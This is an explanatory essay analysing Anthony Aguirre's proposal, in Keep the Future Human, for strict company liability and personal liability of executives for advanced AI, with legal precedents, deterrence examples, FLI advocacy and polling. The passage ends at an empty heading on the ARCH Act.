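# Anthony Aguirre's proposal for personal liability of AI executives in Keep the Future Human

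## What does Aguirre propose, and who would be liable?

In March 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre published the essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that nobody should build artificial intelligence (AI) that works on its own, across most fields, at or above the level of top human experts, until its makers can guarantee that it is safe. The laws he proposes to that end include new liability rules. Companies that create or host such a system would pay for the harm it does even if they had taken care. Their executives and board members would be personally liable in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

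Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and has worked on cosmology, gravitation and statistical mechanics. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an international non-governmental organization focused on transformational technology, especially AI, according to Silicon Flatirons' biography *Anthony Aguirre*. He was FLI's executive director when *Keep the Future Human* came out and is now its president and CEO, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*. He wrote the essay in his own name, and says in the acknowledgments that it is compatible with FLI's official position but not a statement of it.

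### Four measures to close the gates

Aguirre says he aims to close the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms even the combined expertise of humanity. Definitions of AGI vary, and Aguirre uses the term for AI that combines high autonomy (it acts independently), high generality (it handles a wide range of tasks) and high intelligence (it performs cognitive tasks at or above top human level). He calls the zone where all three are high the "triple intersection", and when he wrote, he thought that only humans occupied it.

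The home page of *Keep the Future Human*, titled *We must not build AI to replace humans*, lists four measures: oversight of computing power, caps on computing power, enhanced liability, and safety standards that rise with risk. Aguirre sets them out in the eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*.

Aguirre's plan begins with counting the arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train and run large AI models. A standards body would define how to count them. Developers would then report the figures for every model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of a thousand AI chips of the kind common in early 2025. Governments would use the same figures to enforce hard caps, initially 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. No system trained by March 2025 had reached the cap on total FLOP.

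Aguirre next proposes liability, followed by a licensing system with five tiers. A system that is weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence would face no requirements. For a system that is strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. Before release, the developer would need a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system's risk is below a stated level. The developer would also have to build in a kill switch that nobody can remove. Only models above the compute caps would be illegal outright, until an international agreement lifted the caps. Aguirre would therefore forbid AGI conditionally, and liability is one of the conditions he expects to keep companies away from it.

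Aguirre wants to rely mainly on strict liability until comprehensive regulation is in place, which takes years. As regulation is introduced, complying with it would become a defense. He writes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk to the public.

Aguirre did not add strict liability for the most dangerous systems or personal liability for executives until the March 2025 version of his plan. In the drafts he posted in 2024, closing the gates meant limiting computation. Companies would register large training runs with a US agency, chip makers would build in controls so that large computations needed a license from a remote "custodian", and a new United Nations agency would extend the system to other countries. Those drafts mentioned liability only briefly, for developers whose systems impersonate people.

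The change of target partly explains this. The drafts aimed mainly to prevent superhuman systems, and a cap on computation is a crude but measurable limit on those. In the 2025 essay, Aguirre also wants to stop AGI, and he calls a compute limit a "somewhat blunt tool", since computation stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. A liability rule can depend on what a system can do. The drafts had already acknowledged that better algorithms might one day make compute limits useless and force governments to regulate by capability or risk.

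### Strict, fault-based, and joint and several liability

Under the usual rule in US law, called fault-based liability, a person who has been harmed can collect damages only by proving that the defendant was careless or intended the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm, but the defendant is liable even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting is the standard example, because care cannot remove the risk. Aguirre cites as precedent the transport of hazardous materials such as explosives, gasoline, infectious agents and radioactive waste. He notes that the law treats wild animals the same way.

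Joint and several liability concerns who pays when several parties are responsible for the same harm. In a hypothetical case, one company develops a base model, a large general model that other firms build on. A second firm fine-tunes it, or trains it further for a particular use, and a third hosts the result on its servers. The system then causes $3 billion of harm. A court finds the developer 50 percent responsible, the fine-tuner 30 percent and the host 20 percent, but the fine-tuner is insolvent and can pay nothing.

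| | Share of responsibility | Pays if each party owes only its share | Most that victims can claim from it under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | 50% | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Fine-tuner (insolvent) | 30% | $0 of $0.9 billion | $3 billion on paper, nothing in practice |
| Host | 20% | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |
| Victims recover in total | | $2.1 billion | $3 billion |

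If each party owes only its own share, the victims lose the fine-tuner's $900 million. Under joint and several liability, they can claim the full $3 billion from the developer, the host, or both, as long as those companies have the money. This applies even though the host has only one fifth of the responsibility. A developer that has paid everything can recover $600 million from the host, leaving it to bear $2.4 billion. Some courts would instead divide the missing $900 million between the two solvent companies in the ratio of their shares, five to two. The developer would then bear about $2.14 billion and the host about $860 million. Both versions shift the risk of one company's insolvency from the victims to the other companies.

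Aguirre wants both rules to apply together. Victims of the $3 billion accident would not have to prove that any of the three companies had been careless, or sue each one for its share of the damages. Neither rule would make the developer's chief executive personally liable, so that requires a separate clause.

### Appendix C, clause by clause

Aguirre sets out the details in Appendix C of the essay, as a list of bullet points rather than a draft statute. He begins by designating the creation and operation of an AI system that is "highly general, capable, and autonomous" as an abnormally dangerous activity. US courts ordinarily decide case by case whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, weighing factors such as the severity of the likely harm and whether reasonable care could prevent it. Aguirre would have legislators decide in advance. Because the designation covers creation as well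 as operation, it would apply even to a system that did damage during training or in-house testing.

The phrase "Creation and operation" in the liability provision also determines who could be liable. Footnote 118 of Keep the Future Human, attached to that phrase, limits the rule to those who create, provide or host models, and excludes end users. People who fine-tune models presumably count as creators, but the footnote does not mention them. An end user who set an agent to commit fraud would be liable under ordinary law.

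Strict, joint and several liability would then apply to "any harms done by the model or its outputs/actions". Appendix C sets no minimum level of harm, so a developer would be strictly liable whether its agent wiped out a small firm's accounts or blacked out a region. FLI's later model bill, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act) of July 2026, is narrower, as its title indicates.

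Executives and board members would be personally liable "in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct", not merely because their company had built or run a dangerous system. Gross negligence is carelessness far beyond an ordinary failure to take reasonable care. Willful misconduct is intentional wrongdoing, or wrongdoing committed in knowing disregard of the likely harm. If the chief executive in the $3 billion case had followed a sound safety process and the accident happened anyway, the company would have to pay but she would not. If she had released the system after refusing to look at test results that her staff called alarming, a claimant could argue gross negligence. If she had read the results, understood them and hidden them from the auditor, the case for willful misconduct would be strong.

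This threshold is easy to miss in the main text, where the phrase "strict and in some cases personal criminal" liability could be misread to mean that executives are strictly liable too. Appendix C separates strict from personal liability and reserves criminal penalties for "the most egregious cases" of personal liability. Aguirre names no offense, sentence or standard of proof. He also doesn't say whether an executive found liable in a civil suit would owe the whole $3 billion, a share of it, or some fixed sum.

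Most of the remaining text concerns safe harbors. A safe harbor is a condition that, if met, returns a developer from strict liability to the ordinary fault-based kind. Appendix C has five of them, and any one is enough:

- Low compute. The developer trained the model, and operates it, below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. With the caps at their starting values, the threshold could be no higher than 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second of operation.
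- Weak. The system performs, roughly, below human expert level at the tasks for which its developer intends it.
- Narrow. The system has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks, and its developer designed and trained it specifically for them.
- Passive. The system has very little ability to take actions or carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement and control, even after modest modification.
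- Guaranteed safe. The developer can prove that the system is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis puts the expected harm at a negligible level.

To qualify for the low-compute safe harbor, a developer only has to supply credible estimates of total training compute and maximum running speed. For the others, the developer must prepare a safety case and have it approved by a government agency or an auditor accredited by one. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof from the start. A developer that qualifies returns to the liability to which "people and companies would normally be subject". The word "people" suggests that the special clause on executives also lapses, leaving only the personal liability that exists under general law, but Aguirre does not say this explicitly.

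The accounting rules in the essay's first appendix limit the compute harbor. A fine-tuned model's total includes the computation that went into its base model, and the total for a "distilled" model, a small one that learns from the outputs of a larger one, includes the larger model's training. In the invented case, then, the fine-tuner could not claim the harbor just because its own contribution took little computing power.

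Appendix C also provides for injunctive relief, a court order to stop an activity, rather than payment after the harm. Legislation would list the situations in which a judge could halt the development of a system. Aguirre is inconsistent about how dangerous the activity must be. The main text requires only that it is clearly in the danger zone and "arguably" poses a public risk, while Appendix C refers to systems with "a high risk of public harm". This difference could determine whether a court can stop a training run already under way. Aguirre also does not say whether a regulator, a state attorney general or any member of the public could request the order.

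At the end of Appendix C, Aguirre proposes that consortia of AI companies, together with NGOs and government agencies, develop the standards that define terms such as "weak" and "passive". They would also work out how regulators should grant safe harbors and how courts should treat a developer that never claimed one in advance. The companies with the most at stake would therefore help write the definitions, and Aguirre includes no safeguard against definitions that suit them.

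### Which systems the scheme would catch

Aguirre gives fuller tests of autonomy, generality and intelligence in Appendix D, for use in the licensing tiers. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. Self-driving vehicles and financial trading bots pass this test, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does not. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre's examples include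 AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, while GPT-4 does not meet this test.

Aguirre works through three kinds of system himself, and the table adds a general-purpose agent of late 2026.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Liability under the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but limited personal assistant | Strong | Strong | Weak | Fault-based |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Narrow | Strong, if it drives as well as an expert | Fault-based, plus existing vehicle regulation |
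| Highly capable, general but passive system | Weak | Strong | Strong | Fault-based |
| General-purpose agent of late 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strict, unless the low-compute or guaranteed-safe harbor applies |

The car is the simplest case. The narrow harbor covers it, however well it drives, because it does nothing else. The assistant is harder because the two appendices measure intelligence differently. Appendix C uses the tasks the developer intends the system to do, while Appendix D uses the tasks it does best. A developer could market an agent as a helper for calendars and email, where it is no better than a good secretary, even though the same agent writes software at expert level. The agent might count as weak under the wording of Appendix C, but an auditor using Appendix D would reject that classification.

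It is unclear whether many passive systems exist. Aguirre observes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software that feeds it goals and lets it operate other programs. Appendix C disqualifies systems that would become active with modest modification, so a powerful chat model would probably not count as passive even if its developer sold it only for answering questions. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with deliberately weakened planning ability, or building "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do.

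The agent in the last row works through long tasks on a computer without supervision, takes on jobs nobody specifically trained it for, and performs at expert level in many fields. Under the tests in Appendix D, it is strong on every count and therefore qualifies as AGI. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre reserves "full AGI" for AI that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, which is a higher standard. A developer could cite that passage, and the tasks its agent still fails at, to argue that the agent is not yet "highly" capable in the sense of Appendix C. This argument has some force because Appendix C gives no way to measure "highly". But the developer would have to make it to an agency or an accredited auditor, and the developer's own advertising would be evidence against it.

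Such a developer could still try to qualify through the compute safe harbor or the guarantee of safety. The largest models very likely exceed the harbor's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and their compute also counts toward smaller models distilled from them. For the guarantee, Aguirre wants a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. In 2025 he thought formal proof was feasible for "quite short programs and simple properties", and he expected AI to extend it to much more complex ones. Without a proof, a developer would have to persuade the agency or auditor that the expected harm from a general agent, across all its users, was negligible.

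If neither safe harbor applied, the developer and the host would each be strictly liable for the full amount of any harm the agent caused. Their executives and board members would be personally liable only if a claimant or prosecutor proved gross negligence or willful misconduct.

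## Why hold executives liable as well as companies, and does the argument work?

Aguirre spends little space on executives. He gives his main reason for making them personally liable in footnote 120 of the essay, and the rest of the argument is spread over the passages around it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can hold an AI system responsible for harm, so the law must hold the people and organizations behind it responsible.
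2. Fault-based liability works badly for AI. The systems are complex, nobody understands how they operate, and many parties may have had a hand in a dangerous one.
3. Lawsuits take years and will probably end in fines that are "inconsequential to these companies". Executives therefore need to be liable themselves.
4. With their own leaders at risk, companies will probably not develop full AGI until they can make it trustworthy, safe and controllable.
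5. Legislators can act at once. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, and clarifying the rule for the riskiest systems does not require detailed technical standards.

The points about responsibility and fault support strict liability for companies, as does Aguirre's precedent of hazardous materials. That precedent does not extend to the executives of companies that carry such materials. The case for holding executives liable rests on the claims about fines and about leaders at risk.

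The claim about fines fits small accidents better than large ones. After a catastrophe, damages from victims' lawsuits could exceed everything the company owns. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, a company that cannot fully compensate its victims tends to take too little care. This gives Aguirre a better reason for personal liability than the one in his footnote.

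### A deterrence calculation

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a project that would earn $50 billion but has a 2 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. These figures are invented.

| | Society as a whole | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the project | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $5 trillion | $1 trillion, all it has |
| Expected loss, at 2 percent | $100 billion | $20 billion |
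| Expected result | $50 billion worse off | $30 billion better off |

The company goes ahead, even under strict liability, because it can lose only a fifth of what the disaster would cost.

Now suppose its chief executive expects to gain $10 million if the project proceeds, after allowing for what she would lose if the company collapsed. She considers a long prison sentence as bad as losing $1 billion. If a disaster were certain to send her to prison, the 2 percent chance of one would give the threat an expected cost of $20 million, and she would cancel the project. If prosecutors would convict her after only one such disaster in ten, the expected cost would fall to $2 million, and she would proceed. The threat stops her only if the chance of conviction after a disaster is above 50 percent.

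The result also depends on who decides. A founder who owns 1 percent of the company would gain $500 million from the project and lose an average of $200 million from the risk of collapse. Even if conviction were certain, its expected cost of $20 million would be less than the remaining $300 million. An outside director who expects to gain only $100,000 would vote against the project even at the one-in-ten conviction rate. Aguirre's inclusion of board members therefore matters if they can stop the founder.

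The calculation so far treats punishment as a matter of luck, but under Aguirre's threshold of gross negligence or willful misconduct, executives can lower their risk of punishment by being careful. Suppose that $15 billion of extra testing and safeguards would cut the risk of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The company would save only $10 billion in expected losses, so it would refuse to spend the money, even though society would save $50 billion. An executive who feared a charge of gross negligence would have good reason to spend the shareholders' $15 billion anyway.

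The project would still go ahead, with an expected gain of $25 billion for the company and an expected loss of $15 billion for society. In this example, personal liability leads to more care, but not to the result Aguirre predicts, which is that companies don't build the system. That would require executives to believe that a court could find the decision to proceed grossly negligent in itself.

The fault requirement has the advantage of giving developers a reason to be careful even when they couldn't pay for the damage they might cause. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. A developer with less than $1 trillion would go bankrupt if either disaster happened, so strict liability gives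 it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer choice improves its chance of escaping liability, which Ramakrishnan says gives a company's lawyers an argument for following best practice. Aguirre's strict rule would remove that argument at the company level, but his clause on executives would partly restore it.

### Proving fault

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove fault, but personal liability for gross negligence requires that proof. If fault is as hard to trace as Aguirre says, executives would seem to face little risk of being held personally liable.

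Others share Aguirre's view that fault is hard to prove when AI causes harm. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, observes that people may not foresee or understand what an AI system does, which makes negligence and intent hard to establish, and that supply chains with many layers make it harder to say who caused the harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that AI's complexity can make the facts of a negligence claim too unclear for the victim to meet the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute (2026), arguing for its model bill, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few developers' labs.

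Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge self-driving cars without explaining the neural network, just as they judge human error without explaining the brain. They can look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the accident record, as they already do when they judge a car's design. For general-purpose models, Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine", under which a jury could infer negligence without further evidence if a model did something clearly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. That inference would help a victim against the company, but it would not identify a negligent executive.

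The evidence against an executive would be more ordinary, such as who saw the test results, who objected, and who set the release date. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, already alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. A court can decide that dispute from emails and testimony, without knowing why the model produced particular words.

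Someone still has to obtain the emails. A victim who can win without proving fault has less reason to investigate it, as Ramakrishnan points out in defense of negligence law. The prospect of punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when conduct is especially bad, would preserve some of that incentive. Expert help could also be scarce, because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Aguirre's scheme would therefore need prosecutors or regulators with the power and expertise to investigate executives.

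### Building without a safety case

Under Aguirre's proposal, a company without a safety case is normally strictly liable, but its executives are not personally liable for that reason alone. A claimant could still offer the missing safety case as evidence that an executive was grossly negligent.

Showing that rival companies had no safety cases either would not be a complete defense. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that US courts judge care by what is reasonable, even where common practice falls short of it. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can acquire legal force in the same way. But the tugboat case concerned ordinary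 negligence, and Aguirre's threshold for holding executives liable is considerably higher.

Legal scholars disagree about whether releasing a dangerous system can itself be negligent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who favors strict liability, argues that courts deciding negligence look for a precaution the defendant failed to take. If scientists don't know how to predict or prevent a failure, a court cannot identify one. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless, just as a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that argued in its defense that it could not reduce the danger would invite punitive damages.

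If Ramakrishnan is right, an executive who knew of a 2 percent risk of a $5 trillion disaster, and had no documented reason to think the true risk was lower, could be held personally liable. If Weil is right, she might not be. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by writing more specific triggers. Ramakrishnan suggests two for consideration, which would apply only after a developer had wrongfully caused a catastrophe. Officers and directors would be personally liable if the company had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk, or if it had omitted a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. An executive could check both conditions in advance, but it is hard to check in advance what would count as "gross negligence".

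### The precedent of *United States v. Park*

US law already punishes some executives without proof of gross negligence. Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, an executive can be guilty of an offense because she had the authority to prevent a violation and failed to use it. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975), which concerned rats and mice in a food warehouse.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia. The next year, inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore. Park said he had delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but a jury convicted him on five counts and the judge fined him $50 on each.

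An appeals court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions might have allowed a guilty verdict without any "wrongful action" by Park, such as gross negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show only that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had not done so. They did not have to show that he knew anything was wrong. If an executive offers evidence that she was powerless to prevent the violation, the government must prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. The Court described the demands on executives as "no more stringent than the public has a right to expect" from people who choose to run such businesses.

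Aguirre would therefore set a higher bar for prosecuting the head of an AI company than food law sets for the head of a grocery chain. A rule modeled on *Park* would avoid much of the difficulty of proving fault, but the penalties would likely be small. Darryl Slabe notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offenses with modest penalties. A $250 fine would not deter anyone from pursuing a $50 billion project. Long prison sentences would probably require proof of fault, as they do under the workplace manslaughter laws that Slabe helped introduce in Australia. Those laws allow up to 25 years in prison for officers when negligence causes a worker's death.

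Slabe would prosecute the company instead. If prosecutors proved that its AI system had caused harm above a set threshold, the company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe adapts this from a British offense of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 2025, which puts the burden of proof on the side that holds the evidence. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or run a compliance program under supervision. Prosecutors would no longer need to find an individual at fault, but fines would still be limited by what the company owns, and no executive would go to prison.

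### Indemnities and directors' insurance

Companies commonly promise to pay their executives' legal costs and damages, and they buy insurance for the same purpose. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, lets a company cover an officer's liability to outsiders if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was serving the company's interests. Willful misconduct would usually fail that test, but gross negligence might pass because an officer can act in good faith and still be extremely careless.

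A company's promise to cover its executives' liability is worth little after a disaster that bankrupts it, but insurance can still pay. Directors' and officers' policies typically exclude deliberate crimes that a court has confirmed, and many exclude claims for physical injury. They generally don't exclude gross negligence as such. Depending on the policy, an executive who lost a civil case could therefore have the insurer pay much of the cost, up to the policy's limit. Criminal liability, the other kind of personal liability that Aguirre proposes, is much harder to weaken because insurance can't spare an executive from prison.

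Aguirre does not mention indemnities or insurance. Legislators could restrict both. Federal rules already bar US banks from buying insurance that pays the civil penalties regulators impose on their directors and officers.

### Liability and the search for risks

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that liability after the fact, in any form, may discourage self-interested companies from investigating their models' dangers. An investigation creates evidence that the model can cause harm and that the company knew, both of which help a future plaintiff. Developers' silence is especially harmful because society depends on them for most of what it knows about these risks.

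The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. Victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the company publishes it for anyone to download, so the riskier release may carry less legal risk. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes this worse, because a company under a negligence rule must also worry that a jury will find the riskier release unreasonable.

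Personal liability could strengthen the incentive not to look for risks, since gross negligence and willful misconduct often depend on what an executive knew. Aguirre's safe harbors partly address this, because a developer must present evidence of safety to claim most of them, and looking for risks can help it do so. But they give little incentive to a developer whose system has no realistic chance of qualifying. A better answer is to punish the failure to look, as Ramakrishnan's proposed rule on independent investigators would. *Park* also supports that approach, because the Court held that food executives have a duty to seek out violations. Ramakrishnan still doubts that any change to liability law could fully remove the incentive not to look.

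Petrin, who holds a chair in corporate governance at York University in Toronto, raises a different doubt. As AI systems act more independently, they may cause harm even when no one had the knowledge or intent that the law requires. Petrin expects the law to move toward judging the company as a whole, with only a marginal role for managers' personal fault. He favors reducing personal liability, so that managers would answer mainly for whether they had set up suitable systems and controls.

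This objection is stronger for a bank that uses AI for lending than for a company that builds AGI. Someone at the developer still decides whether to start training, how much testing to pay for, and when to release the model. A gross negligence clause could also punish failure to set up controls. Existing duties are a weak substitute. Delaware directors are liable for poor oversight only if they "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them, although Petrin sees signs that courts are becoming stricter about risks central to a company's business. Shareholders usually bring such claims on the company's behalf, so the money goes to the company rather than to the people its AI harmed.

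### Disasters that leave no one to sue

If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no one to sue, no court to hear the case and no executive to punish. Weil discusses this problem in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He extends it to disasters that would stop the legal system from functioning, and to those too large for any company or insurer to pay for. He says insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion.

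His solution is for courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In the example above, the company escapes responsibility for $4 trillion of the possible $5 trillion, or $80 billion in expected harm. Suppose the project also has a 10 percent chance of causing a minor accident and no catastrophe. Punitive damages of $800 billion for that accident would add $80 billion to the company's expected costs. With the $20 billion it already expects to lose, the total would equal the full $100 billion of expected harm, and the company would cancel the project.

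The method works only if an accident that reveals the danger is likely to happen before the catastrophe. It would also require changes in the law. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those damages may exceed compensation for the actual harm. Juries would have to estimate the probability of events that never happened. Weil thinks rough estimates would do, as long as they were not consistently too high or too low.

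Weil and Aguirre both want strict liability for dangerous AI development, but Weil would add punitive damages and Aguirre would add personal liability for executives. Punitive damages would make the company pay for the risk it took, without a finding that any individual was at fault. Personal liability could influence a decision-maker even when the company has nothing left to lose, but only if someone can prove serious fault. A legislature could adopt both. A Harvard College notice (2026) for a talk by Weil also includes a requirement for liability insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and calls liability the "central pillar of AI governance". Weil told AXRP that the main advantage of liability is that the government does not need to know how to make AI safe, because liability gives companies a reason to find out.

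### What liability leaves to injunctions and regulation

Aguirre describes liability as a stopgap and leaves the prevention of large-scale risk to regulation. By his count, the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. Strict liability could start sooner, with courts working out the details, but the safe harbors that depend on an approved safety case would have to wait until the bodies that approve it exist. Until then, even the developer of a safe system might have no way to claim the protection.

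An injunction avoids much of the difficulty with deterrence. A judge who stops the $50 billion project before it begins removes the whole risk, no matter how much the company is worth or how unlikely a conviction would be. But the judge would need evidence of danger before anything had gone wrong. Most of that evidence would be inside the company, and liability may have discouraged the company from gathering it.

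Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation must oblige developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must let independent parties check that they do. In the 2024 article *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, Ramakrishnan had suggested that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. Ramakrishnan later wrote that they were emerging by 2026.

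## How have Aguirre and FLI pursued the idea since the essay?

FLI now campaigns for criminal penalties for AI executives, but neither of the model liability bills it has written for US states contains any. The bills concentrate on making companies pay for the harm their systems cause.

Aguirre was not speaking for FLI when he proposed personal liability, as he notes in the essay's *Acknowledgements* (2025). But FLI had taken a similar position on strict liability for companies well before he wrote the essay.

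### FLI's requests before the essay

In November 2023, the European Union was considering a directive on liability for AI. Fernandez (2023) argued in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* that general-purpose AI systems should be subject to strict liability because this would encourage providers to innovate safely. FLI also wanted the rules to cover open-source systems, including non-commercial ones.

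The Future of Life Institute (2024) raised the idea in its response to a US Senate roadmap on AI policy. It asked that developing the most advanced general-purpose systems be treated as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability. If an advanced system just below that level caused harm, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it proved otherwise. Joint and several liability would apply to all the advanced general-purpose systems. Systems built for one field, such as medicine, would stay under that field's existing law.

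Aguirre kept the top level of this scheme but dropped the presumption of negligence, so anyone harmed by a system in one of his safe harbors would have to prove negligence. A powerful but passive system could therefore have faced a tougher rule under FLI's 2024 plan than under the essay. However, none of these 2024 requests concerned executives.

### Aguirre's later statements

Aguirre appears to have added little to the clause on executives since March 2025. He has published another essay, *Control Inversion*. According to its subtitle on the Keep the Future Human home page, superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". If executives believed that, they would have a selfish reason not to build such agents, regardless of their legal liability.

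Aguirre returned to liability in *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays on steering AI development away from races to replace people. He discusses the series in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, where liability is one of several measures, including limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. About seven minutes of the interview, which runs for more than an hour and a half, are about agents and accountability.

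In September 2026 Aguirre warned more broadly that unchecked AI development could lead to machines running civilization, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). Later that month, in *Statement* (2026), he welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but said the situation required "practical solutions".

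### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published in March, brought the demand for criminal penalties to a much larger public. FLI counts the Declaration among its projects, and Aguirre signed it. By early December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed.

The signatories come from across American politics. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed. Mustafa Suleyman, another signatory, has a more direct interest in the matter because he co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI division.

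The principle headed "Personal Liability" calls for "criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited child-targeted systems" or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Unlike Aguirre's clause, it does not mention board members or executives paying damages, and it covers products far short of AGI, such as a companion chatbot that a legislature had banned for children. Child-targeted systems were probably added because the coalition includes parents' groups and child-safety organizations as well as AI researchers.

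The most important difference is that the principle doesn't mention gross negligence or willful misconduct. Who could be prosecuted therefore depends on how "responsible" is read. It could mean an executive who was seriously at fault, as in Appendix C, or one who merely had the authority to prevent the violation, which was enough to convict the grocery executive in *Park*. A chief executive whose company caused a catastrophe even though she followed a sound safety process would be safe from prosecution under the first reading, but not necessarily under the second.

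The Declaration is a statement of principles, so legislators would have to settle this. Some supporters also qualified their endorsement. Project Liberty Institute wrote when it signed that some provisions on liability "will need elaboration", and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, said it supports "the spirit" of the principles. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer would support creating a particular criminal offense.

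The Declaration is also less demanding of companies than the essay. It would hold developers and deployers liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do, and for inadequate safety controls. A victim would have to show that something was wrong with the product or the company's conduct, which strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity does not require.

### What the poll found

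FLI published a survey of 1,004 likely US voters alongside the Declaration. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 77 percent agreed with a statement on criminal penalties for executives that repeats the Declaration's principle almost word for word.

The survey ran online on February 19 and 20, 2026. FLI weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote, and performance on attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians. It reports a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 3.1 points, so the weighting seems to have left the poll about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. Even with the larger margin, 77 percent is far above half.

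The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Respondents rated a single statement and heard no argument against it, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters give them. The statement also combines two offenses, so someone who wanted prison for executives who prey on children but had no opinion about catastrophes would probably have agreed. And since the statement does not mention fault, legislators cannot learn from the result whether voters want to punish careful executives or only reckless ones.

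On other questions, FLI asked respondents to choose between two statements. On accountability, 72 percent preferred that AI builders be responsible for harms, with clear safety standards and honest reporting. Only 15 percent preferred to limit accountability to "real negligence and fraud", with light oversight and safe harbors. Aguirre's plan shares two features with the second statement, since it reserves personal liability for serious fault and gives companies safe harbors. Neither statement combined those features with strong oversight.

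The poll supports a modest conclusion: few voters object on principle to prosecuting AI executives. It says much less about Appendix C.

### The ARCH Act

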